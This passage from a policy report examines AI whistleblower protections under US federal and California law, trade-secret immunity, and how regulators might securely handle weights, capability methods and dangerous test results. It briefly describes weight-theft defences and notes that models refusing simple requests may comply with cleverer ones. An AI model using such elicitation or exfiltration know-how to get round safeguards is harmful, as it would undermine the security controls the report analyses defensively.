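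The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Tech Policy Press describes their protection as new in the amendment. Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of amendments to the same bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", which leaves them pending until a senator calls them up.

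Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a third proposal that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 113 of this discussion draft would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. According to Tech Policy Press, the draft shares the Grassley bill's main features to an extent: a reasonable-belief standard, protection for reports inside and outside the company, and a ban on forced private arbitration of disputes. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

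In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as covering transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. None of the federal whistleblower proposals had become law by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

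### More laws to break

The new state laws also widen the DTSA immunity, because it covers reports of suspected violations of any law, including state law. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Breaking the framework can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation.

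Before 2026, an engineer who learned that their company had skipped a promised safety test would have had to argue that the company had deceived consumers or investors. Skipping the test itself now violates California law if the company promised the test in its framework. The engineer can take the evidence to the California attorney general with immunity under the DTSA, and state law protects them from being fired for it.

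This partly answers a criticism of the federal bill in Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which argues that the bill should also cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. Bullock and Arnold had warned California's advisers that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 reduces that problem by requiring a framework, but a company can still word its framework so loosely that employees have little to report.

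These duties are also largely procedural. SB 53 does not bar companies from releasing models above a set level of danger, and METR notes that the Illinois audits will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Because of the word "solely" in the DTSA, an engineer can't use a late incident report to justify handing over everything the company knows about a dangerous model.

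If Congress overrode the state laws, breaching them could stop counting as a violation of law for three years. But the Great American AI Act draft has its own sections on transparency and audits, and breaching a federal duty would also count as a violation of law under the DTSA.

### What the federal bill leaves open

The Grassley bill protects a worker who reports a dangerous but lawful release from retaliation, but it contains no immunity from trade secret claims. The DTSA immunity does not apply either, because the worker does not suspect a violation of law. The company could therefore sue the worker over the secrets in the report, even if it could not fire the worker for making it.

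The bill's wording could make this worse because it forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret without immunity is unlawful, so the worker also loses protection against being fired. The text does not rule out this argument, though it would be strange for a court to accept it, since Congress would have invited reports about technical dangers and then withdrawn protection from those with technical evidence.

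A worker could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, since the bill prohibits threats and harassment, including after employment ends. Bullock and Arnold believe the bill "clearly resolves the NDA issue" because no contract can waive its rights and remedies. That seems too confident, because the clause prevents a worker from signing away the right to challenge retaliation but does not expressly void an NDA or bar a company from suing under one.

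Even a weak suit could leave the worker with large legal fees. The worker could also lose possession of the documents, as Timothy Loftus did. Wilson and colleagues proposed an extension of the DTSA that would close most of this gap, but they urged Congress to pass the Grassley bill, which does not include it.

### One tester, two reports

The table adapts a hypothetical by Bullock and Arnold. A safety tester employed by a large AI company in California is responsible for assessing risk. Tests show that a new model can, on its own, plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause $2 billion in damage. The company first publishes a statement that the tests found no such ability. It later corrects the statement and releases the model with weak safeguards, a release that its framework allows and no law forbids. Each time, the tester sends the test results in confidence to the California attorney general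 and the SEC.

| | False published safety statement | Dangerous but lawful release |
|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity | Blocks trade secret claims; does not prevent firing | Does not apply |
| SEC rules | If the statement may have misled investors, forbid retaliation and bar the company from using an NDA to stop the report | Do not apply unless the company also misled investors |
| SB 53 | Forbids retaliation and contracts that block the report | Gives the same protection, because the danger is catastrophic |
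| Federal bill (not law) | Would forbid retaliation if the tester reasonably believed that the company had broken federal law or ignored a substantial and specific danger | Would forbid retaliation if the tester reasonably believed that the company had ignored such a danger; would not block trade secret claims |

The tester is in a strong position when making the first report. After the second report, SB 53 protects the tester's job and prevents the company from relying on the NDA, but a state law can't add an exception to the federal trade secret statute.

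In Bullock and Arnold's own version, the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, and SB 53 would not protect the second report unless the attacks also threatened more than 50 people. It also would not protect the report if the model only advised a human hacker, because the law's cyberattack provision covers attacks that an AI carries out autonomously. The federal bill has neither restriction.

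### Companies' objections and policies

Companies often object that whistleblower laws expose trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a warning need not contain any. For example, the finding that a model is dangerous may not be secret, even if the company's testing method is. Where a whistleblower needs secrets as evidence, they repeat Menell's argument for confidential disclosure. They also cite federal safety rules for hazardous chemicals, which require employers to share trade secrets with people who investigate accidents or audit compliance, but let employers demand confidentiality agreements.

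They found few cases in which whistleblowers had harmed a company by revealing its secrets, and in those cases the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. Their main example is Theranos, whose blood tests did not work. It supports their point about fraud better than their point about confidentiality, because one of the whistleblowers, Tyler Shultz, also spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. The objection is stronger against a law that protects disclosure to anyone than against the Grassley bill, which Bullock and Arnold said had met no substantial pushback from industry by June 2025.

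SB 53 divided the industry more. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. These positions were on the whole bill, and whistleblower protection was only one part of it.

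Since SB 53 took effect, large developers have had to give risk staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. According to the National Law Review, they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share summaries with officers and directors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It commits them to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who report serious risks to the competent authorities.

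Such a promise goes further than OpenAI's earlier statement that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues point out that this statement left unclear whether OpenAI might punish such disclosures. But the promise does not change American trade secret law, so an engineer in San Francisco who sent test results through the European AI Office's online whistleblower tool would still lack the DTSA immunity.

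## Whether model weights and capability details need stricter handling

The DTSA immunity treats all trade secrets alike, whether they are customer lists or the weights of a frontier model. Menell justified the immunity by arguing that a secret keeps its commercial value when only officials and lawyers see it. If one of them leaks a customer list, the owner loses money and can try to recover it. But a leak of a powerful model's weights, or of instructions for getting a model to design a pathogen, could harm people with no connection to the company, and compensating the owner would not help them.

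### Weights and methods as targets

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights, so the thief could also remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons that companies have to deploy a model safely. It lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into Microsoft's email systems. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public promise.

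LawAI warns that rivals could poach employees, that attackers could use published capability details, and that companies would invest less in research if competitors could soon obtain the results. These are good reasons not to protect disclosure to everyone, but they have little force against the DTSA immunity, which does not cover disclosure to a new employer or a newspaper. Anyone arguing against confidential reports has to show that a secret is in more danger once an official or a lawyer also has it.

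The need for stricter handling is easy to show for weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes what it might take to keep weights from the most capable state hackers. The assumed attack is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in "enclaves", isolated systems inside a network with no outside connections. Only code that the company has tested and signed could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights from leaving even if the other defenses failed. Two people would have to approve critical operations, and employees with the most access would face interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave.

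The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the level is a goal rather than current practice. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. But few regulators could match even the present security of a leading AI company. A whistleblower who brought them a copy of the weights would probably make the weights less secure, and might have to defeat the company's controls to get them. Defeating those controls could also make the whistleblower lose the immunity, which does not excuse unlawful access by unauthorized means.

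Methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance. Some could also make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. A company can lock a huge file of weights in a data center, but a researcher can give away a method in conversation or by leaving a screen in view. The experts consulted for the paper thought attackers of every skill level could readily exploit employees and weak internal procedures.

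A whistleblower's report is therefore much more likely to reveal a method than the weights. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to divide information so that few people know all of it. This would also leave fewer employees who know enough to recognize wrongdoing.

### Villasenor's warning about government databases

John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that government files on AI companies would attract spies. His testimony to a House subcommittee on May 7, 2025, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (Villasenor, 2025), discussed President Biden's revoked executive order on AI, which would have required companies to report how they protected the weights of certain large models, as well as the location and power of their large computing clusters. Villasenor said that a database of these reports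 "would immediately have become a prime target for state-sponsored hackers". The database would not have contained the weights, but hackers could have learned from it how companies protected them.

To show that they might succeed, he cited the breach of the federal Office of Personnel Management, reported in 2015, which exposed information on 21.5 million people. The example is old and involved personnel records, but it shows that hackers can steal sensitive government files on a very large scale.

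Villasenor was discussing reports that the law compels companies to make, not reports from whistleblowers. A compulsory system gathers the same details from every major developer and keeps them up to date, so a spy knows what the database contains and why it is worth attacking. Whistleblowers' reports arrive irregularly, and most would describe a single problem at one company.

His argument does apply strongly to warnings about security lapses, one kind of whistleblower report that the Grassley bill would protect. Such a warning reveals where a company's defenses are weak, and a thief could use it until the company fixes the problem. A regulator that received one would need to guard it closely and act fast.

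Villasenor accepted that the government sometimes needs trade secrets to enforce its rules, but asked it to strictly limit such demands and expressly promise to keep the information confidential.

### The secrecy duties of officials

Federal officials already have a legal duty to keep companies' secrets, which is partly why Katyal trusted them with source code. The main law is the Trade Secrets Act, Section 1905 of Title 18, a much older law than the DTSA. As published by GovInfo, it forbids federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work "to any extent not authorized by law". An offender can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must be removed from the job.

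The words "authorized by law" create a large exception. If another law allows an agency to share or publish certain information, an official who does so commits no crime. Congress could therefore weaken the protection for AI secrets without amending the Trade Secrets Act, by giving an agency broad power to publish what it receives.

The act also does not cover state officials, so a safety tester who sends results to the California attorney general must rely on state law to keep them secret. The section does not mention members of Congress either, though any of them could receive a report under the Grassley bill.

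To convict an official, prosecutors must prove that the official knew a law, regulation or agency policy forbade the disclosure, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. They probably could not convict an official who carelessly stored a report on an insecure computer, even if a foreign government then copied the report.

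A second set of rules determines whether the public can obtain the report. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, if a company had been required to submit the information, courts usually let agencies withhold it only with evidence that its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

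A newspaper publisher asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps every year. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the predicted harm to stores was speculative. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Supreme Court instead gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy.

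The Court did not decide whether the assurance of confidentiality is necessary. Several later courts have held that it is not, according to a law firm's page on the *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. The ruling should make it easier to withhold an AI company's secrets, since an agency no longer has to predict how competitors would use them. But the test is harder to apply to a whistleblower's report, because the company keeps the information private while someone else gives it to the government. An office that received AI reports could reduce this doubt by promising confidentiality on its website, which the Justice Department treats as an express assurance.

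All these rules govern what officials may do with a secret, but they don't determine how well a computer resists an intruder. The DTSA's phrase "in confidence" has the same limit, since an employee can send a file in confidence to an official whose email a foreign government is already reading.

The gap may be widest for attorneys, whom the immunity also covers. Lawyers have a strict duty to protect clients' confidences, but a small law firm that represents whistleblowers is unlikely to be as secure as an AI company or even a federal agency. A professional duty of secrecy is probably enough to protect a customer list, but it isn't enough for a working method of getting a model to help with a biological weapon.

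### What a regulator needs from a report

The statutes do not classify the information in a report by how dangerous it is. The table is an analysis of how a regulator might do so, based on what an investigator would have to establish.

| Content | What the regulator needs | Suitable handling |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged violation | A full account of what the company did, when, and which law or promise it may have broken | An ordinary confidential channel, unless the account describes a security weakness |
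| Test results | The finding, the date, the version of the model and how reliable the test was | Secure storage; any dangerous outputs kept apart from the summary |
| Method behind a dangerous result | At first, only how much skill, time and money it took | Specialists only, in a secure room, if they have to repeat the result |
| Model weights | Almost never a copy; a supervised chance to run the model | Weights stay with the company |

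The tester whose company falsely stated that its model could not carry out cyberattacks needs only that statement and an internal summary of the results to show that it was false. The prompts that produced the attacks and the software flaws that the model exploited would add little at this stage, and they would be the most useful part of the file to a criminal.

The company may reply that the test was faulty. Investigators would then have to run the model themselves, as Katyal foresaw. They might also need the method used in the test, because a model that refuses a simple request may comply with a cleverer one. But they could run the model on the company's own computers. The main risk is that the company gives them a safer version. A whistleblower could help prevent this by supplying a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that identifies a file without revealing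 its contents. If the hash of the model on the company's computers did not match, investigators would know they had the wrong version.

Sometimes the violation lies in how a company trained its model, so a regulator has to learn something about the training. For example, the company may have promised to remove information about pathogens from its training data and not done so. Even then, the whistleblower can begin by naming the dataset and the step the company skipped, and let the regulator use its legal powers to demand the rest.

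Copying less also puts the whistleblower in a safer legal position. A two-page summary is easier to defend as "solely" for reporting a violation than thousands of files are. An employee who reports from memory has no company papers that a court could order returned, as one did in Timothy Loftus's case. But a regulator may find a spoken account easier to dismiss. A whistleblower may also fear that the company will destroy the evidence. That is a reason for the regulator to quickly order the company to preserve its records, but not for the whistleblower to take the weights.

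### Reporting in person

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for employees to report violations while revealing very little. It considers how governments might check one another's compliance with an AI agreement when each side would suspect the other of spying. The two sides would agree beforehand on what a whistleblower may disclose. An employee could describe a possible violation and say what to investigate, but could digitally transfer models, data or code only through technology that keeps them confidential. The parties could also agree on what inspectors may ask, so that a company could learn from its own staff if inspectors were seeking trade secrets.

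Ordinary encryption does not protect employees whose computers or rooms are under surveillance. The paper therefore suggests that they speak to inspectors in a secure building near their workplace. The employer would have to send relevant employees there regularly, and every visit could last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

A domestic regulator could use part of this plan. The designated office LawAI proposed could take statements in a secure room in San Francisco, and the DTSA immunity would cover a trade secret an employee described there to report a suspected violation. Regular visits by the whole staff would be harder to arrange, because companies would have to cooperate or Congress would have to compel them. Baker and colleagues concede that a company could defeat the system by letting only a few loyal employees know about a violation. Meeting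 in person also does little to protect a method an employee can explain in a few sentences, since the official can repeat it.

Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker or a trusted coordinator in private, so that someone can fix it before criminals find out. A government office could handle dangerous AI capabilities in a similar way by sending each report to the agency best able to respond, such as a health agency for biological threats. Each additional agency increases the risk of a leak. The office could limit this risk by passing on the finding but withholding details of how the company built the model, which a health agency would rarely need to prepare a defense.

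### Thirty whistleblowers and the problem of silence

Strict handling protects secrets only if employees use the official channel. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some evidence on how whistleblowers behave. It covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used news reports, interviews and academic work to answer 58 questions about each case.

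At least 57 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The record is unclear in some cases, so the share could be as high as 67 percent. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Half made their first report to someone inside the organization. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone to someone outside it.

The sample is small and includes only famous people whose reports had some effect. Someone who told a manager, got the problem fixed and kept their job would be unlikely to appear in it, so the true rate of retaliation may well be lower. The finding that people moved to outside recipients is more credible, because Beri and Baker found the same pattern in earlier research that did not depend on famous cases. But their figure for outside reports combines those made to regulators and journalists, so it can't show how many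 people went to the press because a regulator had ignored them.

Other details suggest why some whistleblowers might go to the press instead of a regulator. In at least 40 percent of the cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on a report. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and critics say that the team of 30 to 50 people who sort them is far too small. All four whistleblowers in the sample who sought anonymity took their information to journalists or to WikiLeaks, and two of them later lost that anonymity. This fits the idea that a regulator must offer anonymity to compete with the press, though four cases prove little.

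Anonymity is difficult to combine with strict handling. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. But the safest way to convey a dangerous method is to explain it in a guarded room, where an official sees the employee's face. A regulator could split reporting into two steps. The employee would first send an anonymous outline with no technical secrets, then decide whether to meet an official only after learning that the office took the matter seriously.

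An employee who reports to a regulator and hears nothing for months can stay silent or go to a journalist, who has no duty to keep a company's secrets and may want far more documents than a regulator would need. A slow regulator can therefore put AI secrets at risk even if nobody breaks into its computers. Funding staff who can understand the reports may improve security as much as building a secure room.

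It would help if the office acknowledged every report and promised a first decision by a deadline of, say, 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the employee could take the same short report to a congressional committee with secure facilities, which would keep the information inside the government. The hardest case is a regulator that agrees the model is dangerous but has no legal power to act, because the model would stay on sale even though the employee had followed every rule for protecting the secret.
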